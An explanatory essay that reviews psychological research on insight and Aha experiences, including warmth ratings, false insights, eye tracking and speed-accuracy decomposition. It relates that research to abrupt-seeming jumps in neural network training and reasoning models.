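# Sudden insight and gradual learning: what human "aha" moments imply for jumps in AI abilities

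## What "sudden" can mean in a mind and in a neural network

In the psychology of problem solving, insight means solving a problem, or finding a better strategy, by understanding the problem in a new way. People usually say an insight came all at once, but psychologists have disagreed for much of the past century over whether the underlying process is just as sudden. Researchers who train artificial neural networks now face a related question. Some networks make almost no visible progress on a task for a long stretch of training and then master it quickly, even though each training step changes them only slightly.

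A matchstick puzzle shows what the psychologists are arguing about. The sticks read VI = VI + VI in Roman numerals, and the solver must make the equation true by moving one stick. Most people first try rearranging the numerals, since people normally change the numbers in an equation, but that doesn't work here. The solution is to take the vertical stick out of the plus sign and lay it flat beside the other one, which makes a second equals sign and gives VI = VI = VI. In *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalić, Graf and colleagues, 2019), 43% of 61 psychology students solved this puzzle within five minutes. In the same time, 70% solved a companion puzzle, VIII = VI + IV, which can be solved by rearranging a numeral (VI becomes IV).

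An impasse is a period in which the solver makes no visible progress. It can last from a moment to years, according to *The irreconcilability of insight*, and researchers disagree about whether insight requires one. Restructuring is a change in how the solver represents the problem, rather than a further step within the old representation. Here it means dropping the assumptions that only the numerals can change and that an equation has just one equals sign. The Aha experience is the mixture of suddenness, surprise, pleasure and certainty that people report feeling with some solutions.

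Restructuring a problem does not always produce the answer immediately. After five minutes, Bilalić and colleagues told the students who were still stuck that they could change the operators too. This hint removed the more obvious of the false assumptions, but only two students solved the puzzle in the next twenty seconds.

### Feeling, performance and process

"Sudden" can describe the solver's experience, the solver's performance or the change that produced it. Felt suddenness is how abrupt a change seems to the person who has it. A behavioural jump is a steep rise in measured performance over a period that is short relative to what came before, such as a correct answer after four minutes of failure. The underlying change is the change in knowledge, brain activity or network weights that produces the behaviour, and it may be fast or slow. The three kinds of suddenness often occur together,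 but each can occur alone, so observing one doesn't establish the others.

The Aha feeling does not require restructuring. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles of this general kind, asked for the first move they considered, and afterwards asked how much the solution felt like an Aha moment. Ratings were highest when the first move was already correct. If the feeling marked restructuring, they should have been highest when a solver began on the wrong track and recovered. The students gave a single overall rating, with no definition of "Aha", so the result does not separate felt suddenness from pleasure at being right. It does make the rating a poor guide to how the solver got there. People also report Aha experiences for wrong answers, where performance has not improved.

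Performance can jump without the person reporting an insight. In *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (2023), Löwe, Touzo and colleagues had 99 people judge the direction of moving dots. Partway through, without announcement, the colour of the dots began to indicate the correct answer. Accuracy on the hardest trials then jumped in 49 people, ten of whom did not say afterwards that they had used the colour. The same test found a jump in 46 of 99 small neural networks, each with two inputs and one output, which are not thought to feel anything. In the networks that jumped, learning about colour had begun within a few trials of its becoming useful, so the underlying change started well before the jump in performance.

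### A threshold can make slow progress feel sudden

Suppose that evidence for the right answer builds up in a solver's brain at one unit a second, and that the solver becomes aware of the answer at 60 units. An experimenter asks about progress every second. The solver reports nothing for 59 seconds, then gives the full answer at the sixtieth. The solution feels sudden to the solver and the recorded reports show a jump, even though the evidence rose at a constant rate.

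Suppose another solver's evidence stays at zero for 59 seconds and jumps to 60 in the last one. The two solvers give identical reports, and more careful questions about what they are aware of would not tell them apart. The experimenter needs a measure of the evidence that does not depend on awareness, perhaps the direction of the solver's gaze or a forced guess after 30 seconds.

There is good evidence that simple perceptual decisions work this way. In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, Kang, Petzschner and colleagues (2017) showed five people a patch of flickering dots for less than a second and asked whether the dots were drifting left or right. Each person also set a clock hand to the time when they felt they had decided. The researchers used only these reported times to fit a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound. For four of the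 five people, the fitted model then predicted how often they would choose left or right at each level of difficulty. Arbitrary or invented times would be unlikely to predict those choices. But judging the drift of dots takes a fraction of a second and involves no restructuring, so the experiment makes a threshold account of insight plausible without testing it.

### When a change counts as discontinuous

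Whether the first solver's progress was discontinuous depends on what we measure. It can be correctly plotted as a step in awareness or as a straight line in evidence.

Calling a change discontinuous conveys little without naming both the variable and the timescale. A rise that takes thirty seconds looks like a step on a graph with one point every five minutes, but like a gentle slope on a graph with ten points a second. Bilalić and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier eye-tracking study of matchstick puzzles, in which solvers turned to the operators in the final third of their working time. A third of five minutes is 100 seconds, which is long enough for a gradual shift.

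Even with both settled, a steep graph can come from different processes. In a true break, the variable goes from one value to another without taking any value in between, however finely one measures. A steep but continuous rise passes through every intermediate value quickly. The usual S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-k(t-t_0)})$, climbs from 10% to 90% of its height in about $4.4/k$. With $k$ at 0.1 per second that takes 44 seconds, and with $k$ at 10 it takes under half a second, but no finite value of $k$ produces a break. Someone measuring once a second could not distinguish the faster curve from a break.

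A switch between two stable states is different again. *Cusp Catastrophe Regression and Its Application in Public Health and Behavioral Research* sets out the standard model, in which a state $Y$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \alpha + \beta Y - Y^3.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a slowly changing push, and $\beta$ determines whether two stable states can exist side by side. Suppose $\beta$ is 3, $\alpha$ starts at −2, and $Y$ is at rest at −2. As $\alpha$ rises slowly to 2, $Y$ rises only to −1. The lower resting state then disappears, and $Y$ moves up to 2. If $\alpha$ then falls, $Y$ stays on the upper branch until $\alpha$ is back at −2. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. It distinguishes this system from one that follows the S-shaped curve, which responds steeply but would retrace its path as $\alpha$ fell. $Y$ changes continuously even during the jump, passing through the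 values between −1 and 1, where it cannot rest.

Perception can flip suddenly while a stimulus changes continuously. *Stochastic catastrophe analysis of switches in the perception of apparent motion* (2002) applies catastrophe models to displays that produce such flips, with hysteresis. In *Stagewise cognitive development*, Van Der Maas and Molenaar used the same mathematics to derive signs for testing whether children's thinking develops in real stages. These include spurts and test scores that fall into two clusters. Neither sign is decisive by itself. For example, if children each improved steeply but continuously, at different ages, their scores would also fall into two clusters on any given day.

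### How training changes a network

An artificial neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a program feeds it an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the loss. Repeating these steps many times is called gradient descent.

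A network with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Let the output be the weight times the input, let the input and the right answer both be 1, and let the weight start at 0.2. The error is 0.8, and the loss, taken as half the squared error, is 0.32. With a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of the steps, the update adds 0.1 × 0.8 to the weight, bringing it to 0.28. The loss falls to about 0.26. The next update adds 0.072, and each later one adds slightly less. Training a large language model applies the same procedure to billions of weights at once.

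Researchers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints. They can later examine the network at any checkpoint, including its weights, which no one can do with a human solver. But they can only tell that a change happened between two checkpoints, not exactly when. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the seed. Runs that differ only in their seed can learn the same thing at different times. Chance had large effects in the networks of Löwe and colleagues, which had the same design and learning rule but received random noise with every update. Some jumped about 100 trials after colour became useful, others jumped after about 400, and more than half never jumped.

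Since each update is small, there is normally no single step at which a network acquires an ability. Some quantity inside it may still change steeply over a short part of the run, because many small steps in one direction can add up fast, and because the effect of one weight can depend on the values of others. A sudden jump in performance is not enough to show that this has happened. This is true even of grokking, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a network that has seemingly only memorised its training data abruptly beginning to handle unseen data. A smooth curve, in turn, can hide abrupt changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that abrupt improvements on particular groups of examples happen throughout training, and that the overall loss looks smooth because it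 adds them all together.

### Solving a problem and learning a task

Someone solving the matchstick puzzle works on one problem for a few minutes and, after learning the trick, can't attempt it as a new problem again. The people watching coloured dots made hundreds of judgements and found a better strategy along the way, on average 130 trials after it became available. Evidence about solving a single problem, as in the puzzle, does not automatically apply to learning over many trials, as in the dot task, or vice versa.

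The line between learning and using what was learned is sharper in networks than in people. Training changes a network's weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use as it computes answers. A late rise in test scores during training is therefore more like a human learning curve than a person's aha moment over a single puzzle. That moment is more like a language model changing its approach halfway through a written chain of reasoning.

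Some definitions of sudden insight involve both learning during training and solving a particular problem. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an "Aha" on a problem when all earlier training checkpoints fail it and seldom change strategy partway through, and the current checkpoint succeeds more often when it changes strategy than it does overall. This definition uses only the model's behaviour, not its weights or any feeling of insight.

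### The dispute over restructuring

The claim that restructuring is abrupt comes from the Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century, who modelled thinking on perception. Wolfgang Köhler watched a chimpanzee stack crates to reach some bananas and concluded that the animal had reorganised what it saw, much as a viewer does when an ambiguous figure flips. Karl Duncker held that "Aha!" moments always involve sudden restructuring. Vitello and Salvi (2023), in *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*, defend a modern version, in which a solution by insight enters awareness whole and the solver has no partial results to report. The lack of partial results is reasonable evidence about awareness, but it doesn't show that the underlying process is sudden, because a solver whose evidence grew steadily outside awareness would have none to report either.

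Stellan Ohlsson, whose theory of insight centres on restructuring, suggested in 1992 that the sudden appearance of the complete solution is "an illusion caused by our lack of introspective access to our cognitive processes" (quoted in Bilalić and colleagues). Kenneth Bowers and his co-workers made the similar point that a thought that seems sudden to the thinker may still have continuous processes behind it, which *Intuition and Insight* takes up (Zander, Öllinger and Volz, 2016).

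Ohlsson's suggestion concerns the arrival of the complete solution and leaves open how fast the restructuring happens. *What about False Insights?* recounts his further proposal that a solution feels sudden when so few steps remain after restructuring that the solver can picture them all at once. On that view, a solution that still needed many steps would feel gradual even if the restructuring was quick, and a slow restructuring could lead to a solution that felt sudden if it left only a few steps. The speed of restructuring may also differ between solvers. In the matchstick study, raters who looked at each successful solver's eye movements judged 54% of the patterns gradual and 27% sudden, and could not clearly classify the rest.

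## What people report when a solution feels sudden

People who have just solved a problem may misremember how the minutes before felt, so psychologists also question them while they work. Solvers repeatedly rate how close they think they are to the solution. These judgements are called warmth ratings, after the children's game in which players get "warmer" as they approach a hidden object.

Janet Metcalfe first applied warmth ratings to insight problems in 1986. Every 10 seconds, or every 15 in a second experiment, solvers wrote down a number from 0 (cold, far from the solution) to 10 (hot, certain of having it), according to Laukkonen and Tangen's *How to Detect Insight Moments in Problem Solving Experiments* (2018). Suppose a solver's ratings on a riddle run 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 before they give the answer. Warmth rose by one point from first to last, so the solution counts as sudden. Ratings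 of 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 would show a seven-point rise and a gradual approach.

Metcalfe's participants mostly gave flat warmth ratings, which rose by no more than one point before the answer on 78% of the problems they solved correctly (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987, *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*). Wrong answers followed a gradual rise more often than correct ones did, although *What about False Insights?* notes that 52% of the wrong answers also came suddenly. Metcalfe did not test routine problems for comparison, and people might give flat ratings on anything they try to solve.

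Metcalfe and Wiebe made the comparison. Instead of giving numbers, students marked a 3-centimetre line, cold at one end and hot at the other, every 15 seconds. In the larger of the two experiments, they spent up to four minutes on each of five riddles and five problems from a school algebra textbook. In one riddle, water lilies double in area every 24 hours and cover a lake in 60 days. The task is to find the day on which the lake is half covered. People often start by halving 60, but the answer is day 59.

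In the last minute before a correct answer, warmth ratings climbed gradually on the algebra problems and hardly changed on the riddles. For each of the 39 students with usable ratings, Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked the solved problems by how much warmth had risen. The correlation between problem type and rise in warmth averaged 0.35, which means that when one algebra problem was compared with one riddle, the algebra problem showed the steeper rise about two-thirds of the time, rather than the half expected by chance. The difference is real, but the riddle showed the steeper rise in about a third of comparisons.

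The students were also poor at predicting which riddles they would solve. Before starting, they ranked the five problems of each kind by how likely they were to solve them. Their rankings correlated 0.40 with their later success on algebra but only 0.08 on the riddles, which is no better than guessing. Yet some riddles were reliably harder than others, since the whole group's success rate correlated 0.77 with an individual's success.

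The students could not foresee their solutions to the riddles, either before starting or shortly before solving them. Progress may still have been building up without their noticing, since people can rate only the progress they are aware of. The choice of riddles also matters, because Metcalfe and Wiebe picked ones that needed little work beyond the key idea, which left few intermediate steps to make anyone feel closer to the answer. By contrast, someone who has reduced an equation to 3x = 12 can see that they are nearly done.

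### Do flat ratings and Aha reports agree?

Riddles and algebra differ in many ways, and Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted they had no well-defined criterion for an insight problem. Later researchers more often used one kind of puzzle and asked participants after each solution whether it came with an Aha experience.

Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, gave 36 people word puzzles in which they had to find a fourth word that combines with three others, such as "horse" for "power, shoe, radish". Every five or six seconds, participants rated their "warmth", or how close they felt to the solution, from 0 to 4. Between the third-to-last and last ratings before the answer, warmth rose by 2.59 points for solutions with an Aha and by 1.43 points for solutions without one.

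The steeper rise supports the idea that Aha solutions feel more sudden, but the rise was also large, whereas Metcalfe found almost no rise before sudden solutions. Metcalfe and Wiebe's simpler measure, the last rating minus the first, would class many of these Aha solutions as the more gradual ones. Both results can be right if warmth rises sharply in the last ten seconds or so, since ratings 15 seconds apart would usually miss that. Some solvers may also have had a candidate answer in mind when they gave their last rating. The data are too limited to settle this, because people solved most of the puzzles after three ratings or fewer. In the smaller set of puzzles that took four ratings, the curves with and without an Aha overlapped.

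*Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* had people try to work out how a magician had done each of a series of tricks. The result was different again: warmth followed the same course whether or not people reported an insight, which they did on only 29% of 971 trials. Kizilirmak and colleagues point out that this experiment defined an Aha solely as a solution that appeared "out of nowhere", whereas their own definition also included certainty, ease of understanding and pleasure.

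Laukkonen and Tangen tested whether warmth ratings agree with solvers' own reports of insight, using 80 students and 20 verbal insight problems. They counted a solution as sudden if warmth had not risen before it. Among 180 correct solutions with enough ratings, the correlation between this measure and reported insight was 0.08. Solvers reported an insight 76% of the time when warmth stayed flat and 51% of the time when it rose. If flat and rising ratings were about equally common, those percentages would imply a correlation closer to 0.25, so the strength of the link is uncertain, but it is weak on either figure. People with more flat ratings also reported more insights in total, but this is weak evidence of agreement because both totals rise with the number of problems a person solves.

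The mismatch arises partly because a solver can feel they are making progress on a wrong path, then abandon it for an unexpected idea. Warmth rises, but the solution still feels sudden. Laukkonen and Tangen conclude that self-report is the better measure of insight, largely because they consider the Aha experience central to it. For anyone who defines insight by restructuring, the low agreement is a problem for both measures.

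### Suddenness, surprise, pleasure and certainty

An Aha report combines several feelings, and some contribute more than others. For *What about False Insights?*, 70 students watched films of magic tricks and proposed 1,778 solutions, of which 37% were correct. After each one they rated the overall Aha on a scale from 0 to 100 and then rated separate aspects of the experience. The correlations with the overall Aha were:

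| Aspect | Correlation with overall Aha rating |
|---|---|
| Pleasure | 0.66 |
| Certainty | 0.58 |
| Suddenness | 0.49 |
| Relief | 0.49 |
| Drive to continue | 0.28 |
| Surprise | 0.07 |

The instructions may have inflated the ratings for suddenness and certainty by telling students that an Aha is a solution that dawns suddenly and needs no checking. The experimenter also snapped their fingers to illustrate it. The instructions did not mention pleasure, so its first place is stronger evidence of what the students felt.

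Surprise did badly, even though most descriptions of insight include it. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) also asked people about surprise in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, using riddles and word puzzles. *What about False Insights?* quotes correlations of 0.29 to 0.48 from their data. Surprise may depend on the task, since people watching a magician already expect a trick.

The magic tricks also allowed a test of Ohlsson's proposal that a solution feels sudden when few steps remain after the key idea. In 24 tricks a single realisation gave the whole method, and in 11 the solver still had to work out further steps. Students rated their correct solutions to the one-step tricks as more sudden (55.7 against 47.1), which fits the proposal, though the other tricks took no longer to solve. Overall Aha ratings did not differ between the two groups, so a solution can feel less sudden without being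 less of an Aha.

### When the first idea is already right

Wiley and Miller found that Aha ratings were highest when the first move was already correct, which is the most direct evidence against treating the Aha as a sign of restructuring. Students worked on four puzzles: two matchstick sums, a triangle of coins to turn upside down and a matchstick fish to turn around. They typed their first move as soon as they had read a puzzle, then had three minutes to solve it. If they found a solution, they rated how much it felt like an Aha, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much").

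The analysis covered 1,164 attempts, excluding puzzles that students already knew and attempts with no answer. Only 382 attempts ended in a correct solution. In 218 of those the student's first move was right, and in the other 164 the student started wrong and recovered. The recovered solutions did not get the highest ratings on any of the four puzzles. On the matchstick sums, they were not rated reliably higher than wrong answers. On the coin and fish puzzles they were rated reliably higher than wrong answers, but those estimates are rough because only 12 and 20 students, respectively, recovered.

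Wiley and Miller acknowledge that some students may have restructured a puzzle before they reported a first move. This is a serious possibility because they counted a first move as correct only if it named the objects that the solution required and no others, so a student with a correct first move had practically solved the puzzle. Some of these students may have dropped a wrong idea while still reading, then suddenly seen the answer. The experiment can't distinguish them from students who never had a wrong idea. Some earlier studies also suggest that restructuring and Ahas are linked, since they found stronger Ahas when solvers' attention shifted abruptly to the parts of a problem that mattered.

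Wiley and Miller's explanation is that people infer an Aha from cues, as they do when they judge how well they have learned something. A student who finds a textbook chapter easy to read may conclude, sometimes wrongly, that they understand it. With puzzles, the likely cues are pleasure at having an answer and fluency, or how easily the answer came. Both should be strong when the first idea works.

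People also report Ahas in tasks with little to restructure. In *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026) asked 64 students to list items in categories such as fruits, countries and green things, and to say which items came as an Aha. On average, the students picked out 30% of them. The mean strength rating for these Ahas was 3.04 out of 5, the same as for the Ahas they had on word puzzles. Remembering another fruit is very different from seeing that a plus sign can become an equals sign, though the researchers, who did not measure restructuring, think some may occur when people search their memory in a new way.

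Speed can't be the whole explanation, because Ahas in these lists were more common after longer pauses. A better explanation is that the answer comes more easily than the person expected. Someone listing fruits may run out and expect no more, then think of "papaya". *Surprise!* (Becker, Wang and Cabeza, 2024) proposes similarly that solvers keep a running estimate of how long a problem will take and have an Aha when they solve it sooner. *Aha moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors* (2026) supports this link between Ahas and expectations with two large experiments.

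*The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* (Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 160 people who worked on rebus puzzles, in which the layout of words or symbols stands for a phrase. Participants rated each puzzle's difficulty within five seconds of seeing it and again once they knew the answer. The stronger the Aha, the more their rating dropped. The first rating also predicted solving time less well when the Aha was strong, meaning that people had misjudged how hard those puzzles were. Pleasure at finding the answer could make a puzzle seem easier in hindsight, which might explain the drop in ratings, but it could not have affected the first rating.

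If this account is right, an Aha can follow a steady process. Someone who expects to need two minutes but finishes in 20 seconds would have one, even if they worked at an even pace throughout. Help from an unnoticed source should have a similar effect, and *Where Does Eureka Come From?* found that it did. The odds that solvers would call a correct solution an insight were 1.87 times as high after hints they could not report as without hints.

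### Aha experiences for wrong answers

A false insight is an Aha for a wrong answer. If people infer the Aha from how easily an answer comes to mind, an experimenter should be able to produce false insights by making a wrong answer come to mind easily.

In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) used anagrams to elicit false insights. Their 150 students first studied a list of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". The anagrams that followed included lures, such as a scrambled version of "endanger" arranged to look as much like "gardener" as possible. Students gave a wrong answer and reported an Aha on 37% of the lures, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams.

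Part of that gap arises because students gave more wrong answers of every kind to the lures, but a large difference remains after allowing for this. Students reported an Aha for 40% to 50% of the lures they failed to solve correctly, compared with roughly 15% for unrelated words. The list had made "gardener" easy to think of, and the students took that ease as a sign that they had solved the anagram. Grimmer and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the feeling affected an unrelated judgment. People were more inclined to believe a statement if it contained an anagram that gave them an Aha.

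People can even have an Aha without solving anything. When Kizilirmak's participants ran out of time, the computer showed them the answer, and they reported an Aha for 57% of those puzzles, compared with 76% of the puzzles they solved themselves.

Even so, aha solutions are right more often than others in many experiments. Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues (2016) found this with several types of puzzle in *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions*. In *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, more than 400 people solved three kinds of word problem. On the kind that Kizilirmak used, 63% of the answers they attributed to insight were correct, compared with 38% of those they attributed to analysis. Insight answers were also correct more often on the other two kinds.

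Salvi and colleagues suggest that an insight enters awareness only when unconscious work on it is complete, so the solver has either the whole answer or nothing. Someone working step by step always has a partial result and can turn it into a guess as time runs out. Their participants' errors fit this account, with analytic solving leading to relatively more wrong answers and insight solving to relatively more timeouts. But a timeout is also a failure, and it doesn't lower the accuracy of the answers people give. Some of insight's advantage in accuracy may therefore come from less guessing at the deadline rather than better thinking. The pattern also doesn't show that any unconscious work happened, since a solver whose answer came to mind in a single step would also have no partial result to guess from.

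The advantage also depends on the type of problem. In Webb and colleagues' first experiment, students who solved more riddles reported stronger Ahas on them, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.41 for word puzzles and practically zero for logic problems that people normally solve in steps. Wiley and Miller cite other studies that found stronger Ahas for correct answers to logic problems, so it isn't clear which types of problem show the advantage.

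The reliability of an Aha also depends on how often people are right overall. In the magic-trick experiment, 417 of the 1,124 wrong solutions got an Aha rating above the average for correct ones. If about half of the 654 correct solutions were also above that average, then more than half of the strong Ahas came with wrong solutions. This is because there were many more wrong solutions, even though a correct solution was more likely to produce a strong Aha.

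Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) argue that the feeling is useful because it helps people pick out a promising idea without checking it first. The false insights are compatible with this, because right answers usually come to mind more easily than wrong ones, and Grimmer and colleagues got their result by deliberately breaking that connection. An Aha is fair evidence that an answer came more easily than the solver expected, and on puzzles where ease and correctness go together, it is some evidence that the answer is right. It is poor evidence of restructuring, and it can't show how quickly the solver's brain reached the answer. Researchers who use Aha reports to divide solutions into "insight" and "analysis" are therefore also dividing them by how easy and pleasant they were, so a difference in eye movements or brain activity between the two groups could come from ease or pleasantness.

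## Whether solution information builds up before the solution

Solvers are poor judges of their own progress, so psychologists have looked for other signs of it. They have collected guesses, asked people to judge parts of a problem, tracked their eye movements and made them answer early. These are all ways to detect partial information, which is knowledge that favours the right answer before the solver can give it. If partial information grows over seconds or minutes, the underlying change is gradual, even if the solution feels sudden. If there is none until the end, the change is all-or-none, at least in the kind of knowledge the method can detect.

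### Guesses, ratings and glances

Kenneth Bowers and his co-workers (1990) showed people a series of clue words, each loosely associated with the same target word, and asked them to guess the target after every clue. Judges rated how closely each guess was related to the target, and on average the wrong guesses came closer to it as the clues went on. Bowers proposed that information accumulates until the solver becomes aware of it, and Bilalić and colleagues cite this model in support of their own findings. But each clue gave people more evidence, whereas a matchstick puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start. The participants' guesses could therefore have improved steadily even if nothing built up between clues.

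Durso, Rea and Dayton (1994), in *Graph-Theoretic Confirmation of Restructuring During Insight*, tried to measure restructuring itself. In their riddle, a man asks a bartender for water, the bartender points a shotgun at him, and the man says thank you and leaves. The solution is that he had hiccups and the fright cured them. Participants could ask yes-or-no questions for up to two hours. Afterwards they rated how related 14 terms were to one another, in all 91 possible pairs.

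The researchers turned the ratings into a graph that links two terms directly only if no chain of closer links joins them. Suppose someone's ratings put "surprise" and "remedy" at a distance of 5, "surprise" and "relieved" at 2, and "relieved" and "remedy" at 3. In the version of the method that Durso and colleagues describe for ranked judgements, a chain's length is the length of its longest link, here 3, so the graph omits the direct link between "surprise" and "remedy". Solvers' graphs linked "surprise" with "remedy" and "relieved" with "thank you", and non-solvers' graphs did not. Solvers' graphs also differed from those of people who had heard the answer from the experimenters, so the ratings apparently reflected more than knowledge of the answer.

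In a second experiment, new participants rated 12 pairs every ten minutes while they were still working. On average, they rated the two crucial pairs as unrelated at first, then as less unrelated, and finally as related when they solved the riddle. Ratings of the other pairs hardly changed. Durso and colleagues compared insight to dynamite, but added that "a long fuse warns of the impending reorganization". However, the rating task itself may have started the gradual change, because two-thirds of the pairs contained words connected with the solution, and rating "surprise" and "remedy" every ten minutes is close to getting a hint.

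Researchers still use the technique. *Dynamic changes in semantic memory structure support successful problem-solving* (2021) compares people's networks of concepts before and after they attempt a riddle. Two measurements can show that a network changed, but not how quickly. Danek and Kenett (2026) built such networks for 138 people trying to explain a magic trick, only 19 of whom worked it out for themselves. They still describe the time course of restructuring as unclear.

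Novick and Sherman (2003) avoided hints by asking only whether a problem had a solution. They briefly showed people a string of letters. Once it disappeared, people had a quarter of a second to say whether the letters could form a word. The longer the letters stayed on the screen, the better people distinguished real anagrams from unsolvable strings. Novick and Sherman took this as evidence that solvers gather useful information gradually.

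Bilalić and colleagues object that the experiment never measured whether people had found the word, because the experimenters showed the solution straight after each judgement. Suppose 10% of people have solved the anagram after one second and 30% after three, and everyone else guesses with a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy will then rise from 55% to 65%, even though nobody had partial information.

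Ellis, Glaholt and Reingold (2011) tracked the eye movements of 32 people solving anagrams. Each display was a ring of five letters. Four made a word, and the fifth was an extra consonant in a random position. At first people looked at the extra letter as much as at the consonants they needed. Several seconds before they answered, they began to look at it less. The decline was gradual, and it was the same whether or not people said the solution had popped into their heads.

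*Incorporation of prior knowledge and habits while solving anagrams* reports that scanning habits, such as looking at neighbouring letters or at the top of the display, strongly influence where solvers look. Ellis and her colleagues placed the extra letter at random, so such habits are unlikely to explain why people looked away from it shortly before answering. Their result is the best evidence here that information about the solution builds up without people noticing, but it is an average over many solutions.

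### Interrupting solvers before they are ready

In *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action*, Meyer, Irwin and colleagues introduced speed-accuracy decomposition, a technique that corrects for people who have already finished. On some trials, people answer in their own time. On others, a signal tells them to answer at once. Some of the answers after a signal come from people who had already finished, and the rest are guesses. The uninterrupted trials show how many people would have finished by that moment, so the experimenter can work out how accurate the guesses were.

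In a simplified version, let $p$ be the share of people who have finished when the signal comes, $a_f$ their accuracy, and $A$ the accuracy of all the answers together. The accuracy of the guesses is then

$$a_g = \frac{A - p\,a_f}{1-p}.$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, so blind guesses are right half the time. After four seconds, 40% of people have finished, and 95% of their answers are right. A signal then makes the rest guess. If 68% of all answers are right, the guesses are right (0.68 − 0.4 × 0.95) / 0.6 = 50% of the time, so the people who had not finished knew nothing useful. If 77% of all answers are right, the guesses are right 65% of the time, so these people had partial information. The experimenter can repeat this with earlier and later signals to see whether the guesses improve over time.

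*Sudden Insight* (Smith and Kounios, 1996) applied the technique to anagrams in two experiments and found little or no partial information. There is good reason to think the technique would have detected partial information if it were present, because every earlier study using it had done so, though in faster tasks such as recognising words. *Semantic memory and the granularity of semantic relations* (Kounios, Montgomery and Smith, 1994), for instance, used it to study how people judge statements about whether many people own cars or comets. *The Robustness and Applicability of Speed-Accuracy Decomposition* (Smith, Kounios and Osterhout) also tested the technique on simulated data and found it reasonably reliable even when some of its assumptions failed.

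The result supports all-or-none processing. If solution information built up gradually, someone two-thirds of the way to the answer should do better than chance when forced to guess. Smith and Kounios's participants went from knowing nothing useful to knowing the answer, with no detectable stage in between.

That still doesn't show that people solve anagrams by restructuring. A person can solve an anagram by trying one arrangement after another. Five different letters have 120 arrangements, and each wrong one reveals almost nothing about the right one, so this search would also produce no partial information until it succeeded. The method also doesn't rule out information that the solver's brain has but can't use to choose an answer.

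This last possibility could reconcile Smith and Kounios with Ellis and her colleagues, who also used anagrams but found a gradual change. Where people look might depend on information that doesn't yet help them answer. The tasks also differ. A solver who realises that one letter in the ring doesn't belong has made progress, but an ordinary anagram has no extra letter to eliminate. The gradual decline in the eye movements might also have come from averaging.

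### How averages hide steps

Suppose ten solvers each jump from a score of 0 to a score of 1, the first at trial 10, the second at trial 20, and so on up to the tenth at trial 100. Their average score is 0.1 after trial 10, 0.5 after trial 50 and 1 after trial 100. Plotted every ten trials, the averages lie on a straight line, although no solver ever scored anything between 0 and 1.

Aligning the solvers' data by when they answer instead of when they start solves this only if the jump always comes at the same interval before the answer. Suppose ten anagram solvers each stop looking at the extra letter abruptly, one half a second before answering, another a full second before, and so on up to five seconds. Their average viewing time will decline steadily over the last five seconds. Abrupt changes at different times could therefore have produced the curve that Ellis and her colleagues found.

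Cushen and Wiley (2012) made the same objection to Durso and colleagues, whose participants may have changed their ratings abruptly at different times. A gradual average is therefore weak evidence of a gradual process, but the individuals may still have changed gradually, since that would also produce a gradual average.

A statistical model can also make a sudden change look gradual. If a solver spends 10% of the time on the crucial part of a puzzle in each of nine periods and 60% in the tenth, the best-fitting straight line climbs steadily from about 3% to about 27%, although the solver's attention shifted only in the last period. Graf, Danek and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving*, recommend change-point analysis instead, which fits separate lines before and after a break and estimates when the break occurred. The researcher has to specify the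 number of breaks in advance.

A note in *Tracing Cognitive Processes in Insight Problem Solving* explains that its data are simulated to contain a sudden shift, and that the original data, from the matchstick experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, indicate a gradual one. The article is therefore evidence about statistical methods, not about people. This is easy to miss because the article is presented as a reanalysis of the experiment and concludes that restructuring leaves a trace of suddenness. Its criticism also has limited force against the original analysis, which treated the ten periods as separate categories and so did not fit a straight line to them.

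### Following one solver at a time

Cushen and Wiley avoided the problem of averaging by looking at each solver separately. They used a puzzle in which people turn a triangle of circles upside down by moving a few of them. While working, people repeatedly rated how important each circle was to the solution. The researchers plotted each solver's ratings of the crucial circles and classified the curves by shape, 68% as sudden and 32% as incremental.

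The results depended on which circles people rated. Some people rated all of them, and others rated a selection made up mostly of the important ones. Sudden patterns were more common among those who rated all the circles, which suggests that asking about the important ones gives solvers a series of small hints. This strengthens the suspicion that the ratings in the hiccups riddle helped create the gradual change they measured.

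*Closing the gap* (Danek, Williams and Wiley, 2018) found far fewer clear patterns of either kind. The researchers showed 30 students 18 short films of magic tricks, three times each. Before the first viewing and after each one, the students rated how important each of six verbs was to the solution. In one trick, a magician covers a wine glass with a cloth and the glass vanishes. The crucial verb is "flipping", because the magician secretly turns the glass upside down. Another verb fitted a popular wrong explanation, and the other four came from different tricks.

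The rating of the crucial verb rose suddenly before 14% of the 208 correct solutions and gradually before 10%. It stayed flat or fell across the three viewings for half of the solutions, and zigzagged or fitted no category for the remaining quarter. Many of the flat ratings were already high after the first viewing, so these students may have worked out the trick immediately, before the method could record any change.

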